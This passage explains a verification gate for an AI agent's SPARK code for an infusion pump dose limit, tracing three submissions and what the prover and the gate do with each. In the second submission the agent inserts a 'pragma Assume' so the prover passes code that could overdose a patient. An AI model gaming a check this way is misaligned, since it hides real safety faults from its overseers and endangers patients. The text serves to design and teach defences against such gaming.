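--  Amounts are in micrograms. Given is the amount
--  delivered since the current clock hour began.
function Dose (Requested, Given, Limit : Natural) return Natural
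  with Pre  => Given <= Limit,
       Post => Dose'Result = Natural'Min (Requested, Limit - Given);
```

The pump should deliver the requested amount or whatever remains of the limit, whichever is smaller. The gate works in five steps:

1. The engineers lock the specification, the tool settings and the list of units that may be outside SPARK. The agent can write only the function's body and its own helper code.
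2. The gate compares the locked files with the approved copies and rejects the submission if they differ.
3. It rejects any assumption, justified message, proof-skipping annotation or unlisted excluded unit. It also rejects new links to code in other languages, because GNATprove would trust their contracts.
4. It runs GNATprove on a clean copy, treats unproved checks as errors and confirms that the tool analysed every unit that should be in SPARK.
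5. If the agent needs an exception, a named engineer who didn't request it must approve it for that line and that version of the code.

The agent's first submission adds the two amounts before comparing them with the limit:

```ada
if Given + Requested <= Limit then
   return Requested;
else
   return Limit - Given;
end if;
```

If `Given` is 1,000 and a faulty keypad requests 2,147,483,647, the sum overflows. With run-time checks switched off, a typical processor would produce a negative sum, which is below the limit, so the pump would try to deliver the whole request. GNATprove can't prove the addition safe, so the gate rejects the code.

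The second submission keeps the same code but puts an assumption in front of it:

```ada
pragma Assume (Requested <= Limit - Given);
```

GNATprove now treats every request as within the limit, so it can prove both the addition and the postcondition, and on its own it would report no failures. But the gate rejects the submission at step 3, and an engineer asked for an exception should refuse, because nothing stops a patient from requesting more than the limit.

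The third submission replaces the first line with a safe comparison and drops the assumption:

```ada
if Requested <= Limit - Given then
```

The code passes even though its specification is wrong, because GNATprove proves everything and nothing needs approval. The specification limits the drug delivered in each clock hour, but the doctors' limit applies to any 60 minutes. With a limit of 1,000 micrograms, a patient could receive 1,000 at 10:59 and another 1,000 at 11:00.

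| Submission | GNATprove alone | Whole gate |
|---|---|---|
| Code that can overflow | Rejects | Rejects |
| The same code with an assumption | Accepts | Rejects |
| Correct code for the wrong specification | Accepts | Accepts |

A more powerful prover wouldn't find the mistake, and neither would a tester who worked from the contract, because that tester would expect the second dose. A pharmacist would find it by testing the pump against the doctors' original requirement, with one request just before the hour and one just after.
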